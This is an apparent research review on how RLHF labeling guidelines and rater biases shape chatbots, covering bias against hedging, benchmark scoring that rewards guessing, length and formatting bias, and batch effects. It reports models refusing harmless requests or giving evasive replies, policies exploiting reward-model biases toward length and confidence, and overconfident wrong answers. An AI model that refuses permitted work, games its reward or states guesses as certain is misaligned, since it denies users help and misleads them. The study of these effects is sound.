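Expressions of certainty and uncertainty were both slightly more common in rejected responses. In direct comparisons, responses that expressed uncertainty won 9% less often than plain statements and 8% less often than responses that expressed certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but do not prefer certainty in itself.

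The researchers also tested a public reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86. These gaps are much larger than the small differences in the labels. But an opening without an answer doesn't resemble the complete responses in the training data, so the test may overstate the penalty on a complete hedged answer.

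*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on complete answers. All of them preferred a wrong answer stated directly to a wrong answer stated with uncertainty, although the second is less misleading. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

If training amplifies this preference, RLHF should make models sound surer of themselves, and Zhou and colleagues found that it did. The original GPT-3 and a version fine-tuned on human instructions used more expressions of uncertainty than of certainty, while the version trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty. The Llama 2 models also shifted toward certainty after fine-tuning and RLHF. When the researchers asked nine chatbots to express their confidence, 47% of the answers that contained an expression of certainty were wrong.

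This preference harms users. In another of the study's experiments, 25 people saw hard questions about capital cities and the start of an AI's answer, and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on the AI almost 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or made a plain statement, and looked the answer up about 90% of the time when it sounded unsure. Readers therefore treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one, and a rater who marks down "I'm not sure" removes the warning that would have led the user to check.

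None of this research varied the labeling guidelines. Zhou and colleagues pooled four datasets from different projects with different instructions, so a strong bias in one could account for the average. One dataset is described as synthetic, so its labels may not reflect human preferences at all. Hedged answers lost slightly more often in the pooled data, which is equally consistent with raters disliking uncertainty and with raters following a guideline that asks for direct answers.

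Anthropic's instructions make the first explanation more likely for its own data. Anthropic asked workers to reward humility and be suspicious of strong factual claims, but the reward models still scored thorough, confident answers above admissions of ignorance. The shared bias went against the written guideline, as one would expect if raters lean towards confident answers whatever their instructions and don't have time to check facts.

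### Scoring rules that never reward "I don't know"

Written rules do discourage uncertainty in the benchmarks that developers use to compare finished models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations and found that only WildBench gives even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Most of the others mark each answer as either right or wrong.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, a model that has probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p) × c points from answering. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know" whenever p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and if a wrong answer loses 3 points, only when it is more than 75% sure. With right-or-wrong grading, c is 0, so the model should always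 guess, even when it has almost no chance of being right.

Partial credit doesn't necessarily change this. In WildBench, a model grader scores replies to real users' questions on a 10-point scale. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), its rubric suggests a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair response with minor hallucinations (false statements made up by the model). A grader who follows that rubric will tend to prefer a partly invented answer to an honest "I don't know", however much the grader values honesty. Unlike the raters' dislike of hedging, this preference is written into the rubric, so the benchmark's maintainers could remove it by revising the rubric.

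These scoring rules affect training less directly than labeling guidelines do. They matter if developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model, or train on similar questions with similar grading. The calculation shows what a model that maximizes its score would do, but not how much of the overconfidence in current chatbots comes from benchmarks and how much from preference comparisons.

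A labeling guideline can contain the same rule without anyone intending it. If a rubric gives points for answering the question and for completeness, and deducts them only for errors the rater notices, then c is small for errors that are hard to find. Suppose a noticed error loses 3 points, an unnoticed one loses none, and raters notice one wrong answer in five. The average penalty is then 0.6 points, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than about 38% sure, though the rubric's writers intended a threshold of 75%.

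### Over-refusal in 2025 and 2026

Some developers have since built a penalty for evasion into their training data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes preference data with an explicit order of priority. If either of two responses violated the company's policies, Anthropic preferred the one with the lesser violation. If neither did, it preferred the more helpful one. Under this rule, a refusal can't be preferred over a safe and useful reply to the same request, as it easily could when workers looked only for harm. Anthropic reported that the model made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals than its predecessor. In February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest rate of over-refusal of any recent Claude model.

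OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier models had learned to either comply with a request or refuse it. The new training method, which OpenAI calls safe completions, rewards the most helpful response that stays within the safety policy, so the model can answer part of a risky question or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI had already experimented with the rule-based rewards that Mu and colleagues describe.

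These changes address the fault that Anthropic identified in 2022, and refusals of harmless requests have fallen, at least by the companies' own measurements. But each new model also differs from the last in size, training data and much else, so the improvement can't be credited to the new rules alone. The companies also choose which harmless requests to test, and this affects the measured refusal rate. Almost any current model will refuse very few everyday questions, but the same model can refuse a much higher share of legitimate questions about poisons or computer security.

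## Do guidelines cause the preference for long, formatted answers?

Models trained with RLHF also tend to write long answers, often with headings and bullet points. Length bias is the tendency of raters or reward models to favor longer responses by more than their quality justifies. Guidelines are a plausible cause, since developers want thorough answers and may ask for them in their instructions. But people might favor long answers without any instruction, and some long answers are better.

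### How much of the gain was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-7B. They used three sets of preference comparisons, and answers became longer with all three.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer answer preferred | Mean tokens before RLHF | Mean tokens after RLHF | Reward gain unrelated to length |
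|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | People comparing answers to open-ended questions | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | Upvotes on answers to technical questions | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | Pairs that a language model generated | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers, yet training more than doubled the length of the answers, which is the kind of amplification calculated in Section 4.

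To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each group. If training had improved the answers in other ways, rewards would have risen within the groups too. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 points overall but by only about 0.02 within the groups. The second figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the two sets of answers closer together, 15% of the gain was unrelated to length. The share unrelated to length was high on Stack, perhaps partly because answers there were already close to a length limit before training.

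Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length and was highest at a fixed target, 156 tokens for WebGPT. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of simulated comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. The length-only reward also did about as well on Stack (59% against 58%) and RLCD (64% against 63%). Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favor long answers themselves.

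Longer answers did not always win, however. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each WebGPT question from the starting model and kept the longest, the kept answers averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of comparisons. The policy trained on length won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy learned to be more descriptive.

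The reward models' scores depended on length much more than the labels did. On WebGPT, the rewards for eight answers to the same question had an average correlation of 0.72 with their length. The researchers discarded comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. The correlation disappeared when they trained a reward model on the remaining comparisons, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The original model seems to have learned mostly to favor longer answers from these labels.

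### Newer reward models and newer labels

By 2026, some reward models preferred short answers instead. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer each correct version to the wrong answer equally often.

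A model published in 2023 usually preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, but it did no better than chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models did worse when the correct answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and the researchers conclude that this can overcorrect, making a model prefer a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one.

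Human labels still favor longer answers, but the size of the preference varies widely. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined preference data in which preferred responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a gap of less than 2%. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, and that answers that won more often tended to score lower on safety-critical criteria.

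The most direct measurement comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, following instructions to be more or less deep, precise and complete. When 51 practicing lawyers compared the documents, they preferred the better one 66.9% of the time. But the better document was also longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the lawyers may have been responding to quality, length or both.

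The researchers therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. They kept the better document in each pair and had the model rewrite the weaker one, making it longer than the better one by about as many words as it had been shorter before. The share of choices that went to the better document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths changes nothing else, the two win rates can be written as

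- before: 50% + Q + L
- after: 50% + Q − L

where L is the advantage from being longer and Q is the advantage from everything else. Solving for the two gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0 points, so about 66% of the better document's original advantage went with its length. The 95% interval for this share is wide, from about 44% to 94%. The rewritten documents may also have gained useful analysis as they grew, and in that case L includes some quality.

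The size of the length gap made little difference in the original comparisons. The better document won 64.0% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest. The lawyers may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much longer it was, which doesn't fit the constant bonus per token assumed in Section 4.

### Instructions about length

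At least one published guideline invites long answers. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a sample from a company that recruits people to label data, has raters write a prompt and then rank the model's answers to it. It tells them to write open-ended prompts that "encourage detailed responses" and to avoid yes/no questions. Raters rank the answers on helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness, in that order. Accuracy includes having "all relevant information", and none of the three definitions penalizes unnecessary length.

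The rule about prompts could produce a preference for longer answers even if raters judge every answer sensibly. Suppose the longer of two answers wins 62% of comparisons on open-ended prompts but only 38% on quick questions, where people want a short reply. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, longer answers win half the time. If nine prompts in ten are open-ended, they win about 60%, and a reward model that can't tell the two kinds apart will favor length on quick questions too. A better reward model might learn both preferences, but it would have few quick questions to learn from. Mercor offers this text as a sample, so it is not evidence of what any developer used.

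OpenAI (2022) gave a different explanation when it launched ChatGPT. It said the model was often excessively verbose, partly because of over-optimization and partly because of bias in the training data, since "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive". The announcement doesn't include the trainers' instructions, so they may have been following a guideline that praised comprehensive answers, or they may have preferred longer answers without being told to.

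For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues gave labelers six examples of helpful behavior, including "not giving overly long or rambling answers". OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from slight differences in data collection. If ChatGPT's trainers had a similar instruction, they preferred long answers in spite of it. But OpenAI revised its instructions during the InstructGPT project, and it is unclear whether the people who labeled training data for either model ever saw this instruction.

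Other projects also wrote instructions against padding. Raters for *HelpSteer2* (2024), a public preference dataset, ticked a box if a response contained irrelevant information, and their definition of a coherent response excluded repetition. They also scored verbosity separately from helpfulness, which lets researchers check whether raters give higher helpfulness scores to wordier responses that are equally correct. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) asked a model to score responses for helpfulness and reminded it that "longer responses are not necessarily better".

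Instructions like these show that researchers expected a length bias, but only labels can show whether the instructions worked. *JudgmentBench* has some relevant data because the same lawyers also scored documents using rubrics that experts had written for each task. The rubrics awarded points for specific content and deducted points for faults such as irrelevant material. Each lawyer alternated between tasks with rubrics and tasks with direct comparisons, in a random order.

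With the rubrics, the better document scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting a tie as half. The better document was almost always the longer one, so the lawyers' preference for length must also have been much weaker than in direct comparisons. The rubrics may have weakened it by missing most differences between documents, including real ones in quality, rather than by correcting a bias. When Yang, Chen and colleagues compared documents of different quality on single criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The penalty for irrelevant material probably didn't weaken the preference, since removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings.

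### Longer answers win without a guideline

In two of the three datasets that Singhal and colleagues used, no rater worked from a labeling guideline, but longer answers still won more often than shorter ones. This tendency was stronger in both than in the third dataset, WebGPT, where people compared answers for a research project.

The RLCD dataset is weak evidence of what people prefer. Its developers generated the better and worse replies by giving a model different prompts, for example by adding an instruction to be unhelpful. An unhelpful reply is likely to be short, so the difference in length comes partly from how they made the pairs. Votes on technical answers are better evidence because the voters chose for themselves what to reward. They may have favored longer answers because those explained more or covered more cases.

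These datasets show that raters can prefer longer answers without a guideline. They can't show how much the WebGPT guideline strengthened or weakened that preference, because the questions, answers and voters all differed. The preference may be smaller in WebGPT because its instructions restrained raters, or because its answers differed less in length.

Public chatbot arenas, where users vote on pairs of anonymous answers, also have no project raters. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's arena, warns that models with longer, more confident or more conversational answers may win votes even when the information is no better. It suggests that some users don't read both answers carefully, and that many such effects come from human judgment in general. The researchers did not measure these effects in the arena.

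Raters can also favor length when asked to judge something else. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) collected judgments in several languages on separate criteria such as relevance, truthfulness and safety. The preference for longer responses was strongest in Hindi, where raters chose the longer response 85.6% of the time when judging relevance. A longer response may cover more of the request, but length alone doesn't make it more relevant. If the criteria were the same in every language, the difference between languages came from the raters or the responses.

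This evidence suggests that guidelines contribute to this preference mainly through what they omit. Raters seem to arrive already preferring longer answers, partly because length is easy to judge and facts are hard to check (Section 2). A guideline that doesn't mention length leaves this preference in place, and one that asks for complete answers gives raters a reason to act on it. The guidelines for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), a volunteer-built dataset, put factual accuracy and helpfulness "first and foremost" and told raters to read each reply thoroughly and research whether it was accurate. These instructions should help, but a long reply takes longer to check, so a rater in a hurry will leave more of its claims unchecked.

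### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is harder to study because it usually comes with extra length and content. Lambert gives a plain and a formatted answer to a question about improving sleep. The plain answer is one 24-word sentence with three pieces of advice. The formatted answer has headings, a numbered list, bullet points and more than 100 words. It repeats most of the plain answer's advice and adds more, such as getting morning light and seeing a clinician if the problem persists. A rater who prefers it might like the layout, the extra advice or both.

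Some guidelines direct raters' attention to formatting. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested how people respond to structure, jargon, length and sycophancy in AI responses. Participants in all four experiments received the same instructions, which told them to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", so the results can't show how people would have judged the responses if the instructions hadn't mentioned formatting.

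Eisenstein and colleagues found lists in about 8% of the labeled replies but in about half of the model's replies after training (Section 4). The raters and their guideline don't seem to have caused this increase, because lists were about as common in rejected replies as in preferred ones.

But a preference for lists could be too small to see in those percentages. Going from 8% to 50% multiplies the odds of a list by 11.5. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the formula in Section 4 predicts that a reward bonus of about 0.05 would be enough to cause that increase. Raters with a bias that small would choose a reply with a list over an equally good one without a list 51.2% of the time. Lists would then appear in about 8.2% of preferred replies and 7.8% of rejected ones, and both round to 8%.

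Real training may stop short of the policy in the formula, so the bias might have to be somewhat larger. The raters may also not have had such a bias, since faulty extrapolation by the reward models, which Eisenstein and colleagues suspect, would explain the lists equally well. Still, a developer can't rule out a guideline effect on formatting just because lists are equally common in preferred and rejected answers.

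A reward model can favor longer answers even when the labels it was trained on don't favor them overall. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in the RLCD data, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Reward models also respond to style in ways that no one has traced to an instruction. *One Bias After Another* found that they score a response higher or lower depending on how closely it resembles the writing of particular language models. In the same paper, deleting one direction from a reward model's internal representation largely removed a length preference, but this did not work for style. Emojis and bold text are probably part of such a style, along with word choice and tone, so it would be hard to isolate the effect of a guideline's remark about any one of them.

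### When a longer answer is better

Some of the preference for length is reasonable. A longer answer can explain a step or warn of an exception, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may reflect how informative an answer is. *JudgmentBench* points out that quality in legal work often consists of covering edge cases, which takes space. A guideline that removed all preference for length would therefore introduce its own error.

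Lamparth and colleagues showed that simply penalizing length in training can cause other problems. They trained a small Llama model with a modern reward model and subtracted a fixed amount from the reward for every token. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions it had to answer in its own words. Its scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy didn't change during training, so the penalty caused the shift. The researchers conclude that removing one bias pushed the model to exploit another.

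In other cases, longer answers did no better. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training on WebGPT, the policy's answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230 and won 49% of simulated comparisons with the longer answers, which is practically a tie. On the technical questions, a policy trained on comparisons balanced for length averaged 148 tokens per answer and won 57% of the time against the standard policy, which averaged 257. These results are more convincing because any preference for long answers among the simulated judges would have put the shorter ones at a disadvantage.

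The value of extra length depends on what it contains, and labels that record only which answer won can't separate useful detail from padding. A guideline could tell raters to prefer the shorter answer when two answers give the user the same useful information, but raters would still have to notice that the extra sentences add nothing.

### Judging the same pairs with and without a brevity rule

An experiment like the one proposed in Section 3 could measure how much difference such a rule makes. Both groups of raters would work from the same guideline, but only one group's copy would include the brevity rule. A search has not turned up this version of the experiment either.

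If longer answers win 55.7% of the time without the rule, as in WebGPT, and 50% with it, the researchers would need about 1,200 independent comparisons per group to detect the difference by the standard in Section 3. If the rule only halved the preference for longer answers, they would need about 4,800 per group.

They would then train a policy on each group's reward model, using the same starting model for both. The WebGPT dataset contains about 19,600 comparisons, so each group would probably need to supply a similar number. The main outcome would be the difference in mean answer length between the policies. If the policy trained under the brevity rule still wrote answers more than twice as long as the starting model's, one sentence in the guideline would not be enough to control length.

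A policy that wrote shorter answers would show that an instruction can reduce length bias, but not that the original guideline created it. To test that, the researchers would need a third group that received no criteria and just chose the better answer, and perhaps a fourth whose guideline asked for thorough answers. If the third group preferred longer answers as often as the group with the standard guideline, the preference would have come from the raters or from real differences in quality. If only the fourth group preferred longer answers more often, the request for thoroughness would have caused the difference.

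Some of the pairs should also have known differences in content. In some, the longer answer would be a padded copy of the shorter one, like the padded math answers in *One Bias After Another*. In others, it would add a fact that the user needs. A good brevity rule would make raters choose the padded answers less often and the answers with added facts about as often as before. If raters also started to reject the answers with added facts, the rule would have replaced one shared bias with its opposite, as the curated training data seems to have done in some of the newer reward models.

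## What happens when the guidelines change partway through collection?

A developer who notices that raters favor long answers may add a brevity rule partway through collection. The dataset then contains judgments made under two guidelines. Statisticians use the term batch effect for a systematic difference between parts of a dataset caused by how each part was collected.

Suppose raters judge 12,000 pairs of answers under the instruction "prefer thorough answers", and they choose the longer answer 62% of the time. The developer then changes the instruction to "prefer concise answers", and raters choose the longer answer in 45% of the next 8,000 pairs. The last column of the table applies the formula from Section 4, with a starting mean of 200 tokens, a standard deviation of 50, a typical gap of 50 tokens between the answers in a pair, and β = 0.5.

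| Labels | Pairs | Longer answer wins | Reward for the longer answer (log odds) | Mean length after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Prefer thorough answers" | 12,000 | 62% | +0.49 | 249 |
| "Prefer concise answers" | 8,000 | 45% | −0.20 | 180 |
| Both together | 20,000 | 55% | +0.21 | 221 |

The pooled rate of 55% matches neither guideline. The developer changed the instruction to get shorter answers, but a policy trained on all 20,000 pairs would write longer answers than the starting model.

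Collecting more labels under the new instruction fixes this only slowly. The developer would need 28,800 new pairs, more than twice the number of old ones, to bring the longer answer's overall win rate down to 50%, and 192,000 to bring it down to 46%.

Mixing guidelines isn't always worse than keeping one. If the ideal rate were 50%, the pooled labels would be about as close to it as the new ones and much closer than the old ones. But the pooled rate depends on how many labels the developer had when the instruction changed, so it would match the ideal rate only by luck.

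The conflict also looks like careless rating. A model that sees only the lengths of the answers would be right 59% of the time overall if it chose the longer answer in the first batch (62% right) and the shorter one in the second (55% right). If it had to use one rule for both batches, it would be right at most 55% of the time overall. A developer who blames the raters for the low accuracy might hire more of them, but the two batches would still conflict.

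### When the model changes at the same time

Other things often change along with the guideline. Lambert says a typical contract for preference data lasts about six weeks, with a new batch each week, and the buyer and vendor use the first weeks to narrow their goals and methods. Developers also prefer to collect comparisons on answers from their current family of models, because a reward model is more reliable on text similar to what the model being trained writes. The same batch can therefore easily introduce both a revised guideline and answers from a newer model.

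In the example, suppose that the first 12,000 pairs came from an older model and the other 8,000 from a newer one. The developer then has only two of the four results needed to separate the causes:

| How often the longer answer wins | Pairs from the older model | Pairs from the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| "Prefer thorough answers" | 62% | unknown |
| "Prefer concise answers" | unknown | 45% |

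The newer model's long answers might contain more padding, and raters might like them less under any guideline. If the longer answer would have won 60% of the newer model's pairs under the old instruction, the new instruction accounts for 15 points of the 17-point drop. If it would have won 50%, the new instruction accounts for 5 points. Collecting more labels of the same two kinds would not distinguish these cases.

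The reward model can also learn to tell the batches apart by style. Suppose the older model writes plain paragraphs and the newer one uses headings. The reward model can then fit both batches by rewarding length in answers without headings and penalizing length in answers with headings, even though neither guideline mentions them.

In training, the policy could then avoid the length penalty by dropping its headings. The labels wouldn't show whether that deserves a higher reward, because raters never compared one model's answer with the other's. Adding five points to the score of every answer in the older style would leave the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged, so how the reward model ranks the two styles depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

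Some evidence for this comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who built a collection of 40 million preference pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make their reward models learn irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text. They could prevent this by having a model write out the preference behind each pair, then using that information to avoid conflicts. They gave no figures and left the results out of the main paper because they had not studied them enough.

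Researchers trained a reward model on each of about 40 public preference datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model had far more labels but did not perform better. It averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4. The difference is small, and the datasets differed in their prompts, models and labelers as well as their guidelines.

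### InstructGPT's changing instructions

OpenAI's instructions to labelers changed throughout the InstructGPT project as the researchers gave labelers feedback, rewrote confusing or inconsistent passages, and got a better idea of what they wanted to measure. They also changed which properties of a prompt labelers recorded, so they could report that 3.9% of the test prompts asked for advice but had no such figure for the training prompts.

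The comparisons changed in other ways too. For the first models, labelers wrote the prompts, because OpenAI's customers rarely submitted suitable ones. In the final data for the reward model, 6,623 prompts came from labelers and 26,584 from customers. Ouyang and colleagues write that most of the compared outputs came from models trained on demonstrations, and some from models that had already been through RLHF. Measuring the effect of one guideline revision would require separating it from these changes.

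The largest documented change came between training and testing, when truthfulness and harmlessness replaced helpfulness as the raters' first priority (Section 1). OpenAI therefore evaluated the model by a different standard from the one it used in training. This change did not create a batch effect within the training data, because OpenAI did not use the evaluation labels to train the reward model.

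The switch probably changed few of the results on customers' prompts. InstructGPT's outputs beat GPT-3's 85% of the time under the evaluation instructions, so it did well by that standard despite being trained for helpfulness. Several problems that labelers recorded, including sexual and violent content, were too rare on these prompts to show significant differences between models. Most requests to write or summarize something involve no conflict between the criteria, so it makes no difference which criterion comes first. The switch could matter much more when the helpful answer is also dangerous.

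### Anthropic's change in test instructions

In 2022, Anthropic also trained and tested its models under different rater instructions. The workers who produced the preference data for training followed an older instruction to consider only harm. For the tests, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an equally harmless evasive one (Section 5).

The researchers compared a model trained only for helpfulness with one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The combined model's lead in harmlessness Elo was smaller than in Anthropic's earlier paper. The researchers think the new instruction caused this by generally raising the helpful model's scores and lowering those of the combined model, which was often evasive.

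Suppose the combined model wins 70% of harmlessness comparisons under the old instruction, a lead of about 147 Elo points. Suppose also that in 30% of all comparisons, the replies are equally harmless but the combined model's is evasive. If workers split evenly on these pairs under the old instruction and always choose the other model's reply under the new one, the combined model's win rate falls to 55% and its lead to about 35 points, although neither model has changed.

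The instruction may also explain why the combined model's harmlessness Elo fell in the later stages of training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming more evasive, which the new instruction told workers to mark down. The same model became steadily less harmful during training on a different measure, a 0-to-4 score from a language model trained to predict how successful red-teaming workers would consider their attempts to get harmful replies. An evasive reply would score well on that measure.

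However, comparing the two papers doesn't isolate the effect of the new instruction. Anthropic had mostly used workers from Upwork and Mechanical Turk before, but switched to Surge AI workers for the new tests. It had also improved its pretrained models and started RLHF from a different kind of model. If some of the Surge AI workers had judged the same replies under the old instruction, the researchers could have measured the effect of the change directly.

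### Safety labels that go out of date

Developers also revise guidelines because the behavior they want has changed. According to Mu and colleagues, OpenAI's safety data can become outdated when its guidelines change as models become more capable or people use them differently. Correcting the data often means relabeling it or collecting more, which is slow and expensive.

Their example policies show why relabeling may not be enough. For some unsafe requests, the ideal response is the brief apology and refusal described in Section 2. For requests about methods of self-harm, the ideal response also refuses, but its apology acknowledges the user's emotional state. Suppose a developer used the first rule for self-harm and later adopts the second. Labels that favored the brief apology are now wrong. If the old pairs contain no empathetic replies, the developer needs new responses as well as new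 labels, because relabeling can mark the brief apology as no longer ideal but can't give the reward model an example of a better reply.

Mu and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping safety out of the human preference data. Raters compare answers only for helpfulness, on prompts that contain no unsafe requests, and a separate set of rules supplies the safety part of the reward. The helpfulness comparisons therefore remain usable when the safety policy changes. The researchers hand-labeled only 518 responses to tune the grader prompts that apply the rules, far fewer than a typical preference dataset contains, but they still had to write the rules and check that the grader followed them.

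### Changes to the work around the guideline

Changing which prompts raters may skip can also change how they judge, even if the description of a good answer stays the same. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* reports, based on internal correspondence seen by TechCrunch, that Google stopped letting contractors skip prompts far outside their expertise, such as a niche question about cardiology. The contractors worked for the outsourcing company GlobalLogic and rated answers from Google's Gemini models for qualities such as truthfulness.

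Before the change, labels on cardiology answers would have come mostly from people who felt able to judge them. Afterwards, they could come from anyone, including people who can't tell whether an answer is true and have to go by how thorough or confident it looks. If Google pooled labels from before and after the change, the labels on medical prompts would contain a batch effect, even though raters were still supposed to judge truthfulness.

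Less time per task could have a similar effect, because raters with less time probably check fewer facts. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a contractor on a project for a leading AI lab says the client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over, while the workforce tripled. But this is one pseudonymous account, and it includes no data on the labels.

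A search found no paper or news report that counts how often contractors' instructions change. Outsiders would find this hard to measure because, as Lambert notes, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

The people and tools doing the labeling can also change. Liu and colleagues collected their human labels over about nine months with fewer than 20 annotators, and more of the paper's authors joined along the way. In the final stage, they added model graders that could search the web and replaced some weaker graders with newer models. Early and late labels could therefore differ even if the guideline stayed the same.

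Raters may also change as they work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish stable differences between annotators from shifts within one annotator caused by working conditions. Lambert lists the effect of repeated labeling on a person's preferences as an open question. If a developer revises a guideline in the fourth week, the raters using the new version will also have three weeks of practice, and perhaps fatigue, that they didn't have at the start.

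Some public data could help researchers estimate how much batches differ for such reasons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. The first wave of labeling ran from April 10 to May 5, 2025, and the second began on September 19. Participants followed their own opinions and had no rubric, so a revised rubric could not explain a difference between the waves. Researchers would need to know which wave each label came from and account for any differences in the participants and the responses.

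Comparisons between separate projects are harder to interpret. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that preferences about response length and content in its data differed from those in another collection, SciArena. It lists differences in the annotators, the collection setup and the responses compared as likely reasons, but leaves the question to future research.

### How bridge items measure the shift

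Bridge items are the same items labeled under both the old and the new guideline. In the example, the developer could take 500 pairs and have one group of raters judge them under "prefer thorough answers" and another under "prefer concise answers". If the longer answer wins 62% of the time in the first group and 45% in the second, the estimated shift is 17 points. The standard error of the difference is

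√(0.62 × 0.38/500 + 0.45 × 0.55/500) ≈ 0.031

so the 95% interval is about 17 ± 6 points, or 11 to 23. With 100 pairs it would be ± 14 points, and with 2,000 pairs ± 3.

This calculation treats the two sets of labels as independent, which overstates the uncertainty when both groups judge the same pairs. Suppose the new instruction changes the winner from the longer to the shorter answer in 23% of the pairs and from the shorter to the longer in 6%. The net shift is still 17 points, but the interval narrows to about ±4.5 points because pairs where both groups agree add no noise to the difference.

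To measure the effect of a guideline change, the developer should collect labels under the old and new guidelines at the same time and assign raters to the two at random. Comparing the new labels with existing ones would be cheaper, but the difference would also include any change in the raters or their working conditions. Labels also change when the guideline stays the same. When Liu and colleagues had people relabel verified pairs without language models, the new labels matched the originals on 81% of objective questions and 76% of subjective ones. The original annotators had been allowed to use them, which may explain some of the mismatch.

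If the model changed along with the guideline, half of the bridge items should come from each model. Their labels fill in the two unknown cells in the earlier table. With 250 pairs per model, the interval for each is about ±9 points, which is narrow enough to confirm that the guideline had an effect on both models but too wide to compare the two effects precisely.

The developer can use the measured shift to correct for the old instruction's effect on the labels. Going from 45% to 62% doubles the odds that the longer answer wins, a difference of 0.69 in log odds. When fitting the reward model, the developer can add 0.69 to the predicted log odds for the longer answer in every old pair. This term accounts for the old instruction's effect, so the reward model doesn't have to learn it. The developer leaves the term out when training the policy.

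The correction assumes that the old instruction helped every longer answer equally. If it mattered a lot for open-ended questions and hardly at all for short factual ones, a single correction would be too small for the first and too large for the second. To check whether the effect differs, a developer would need separate bridge items for each kind of prompt.

### Relabeling, dropping or marking the old labels

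Once a developer knows that the guideline has moved the labels, there are several ways to handle the old ones.

| What to do with the 12,000 old labels | New labels needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel them under the new guideline | 12,000 | The answers still come from the older model |
| Drop them | None | The reward model has 60% less data |
| Mark each label with its guideline version | Only bridge items | The mark may also indicate which model wrote the answers |

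Relabeling is the most thorough way to deal with a changed guideline, and it isn't always expensive. Liu and colleagues estimate that each of their annotated pairs cost $0.10 to $0.70 and that their team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At those rates, relabeling 12,000 pairs would cost $1,200 to $8,400 and take four to six weeks, and the 1,000 labels for the bridge items would cost at most $700 and take less than a week. Their annotators spent no more than five minutes on a pair, so long documents or specialist topics would cost far more.

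Dropping the old labels is simple, and it works well for the feature that changed. With the 8,000 pairs left, the developer can estimate how often longer answers win to within about 1 percentage point. Pooling all the labels would narrow the margin of error to 0.7 points, but the estimate would be 10 points too high.

Discarding the old labels also discards other useful information, such as the first raters' choices between accurate and inaccurate answers, which the new instruction may not have affected. A developer could keep only the old pairs whose answers are about the same length, though this would leave few examples of when extra length is worthwhile. Lambert writes that developers should expect to discard more of the early batches anyway, for reasons of quality. If the old labels are poor, dropping them does little harm. Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs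 to their starting data barely improved their reward model.

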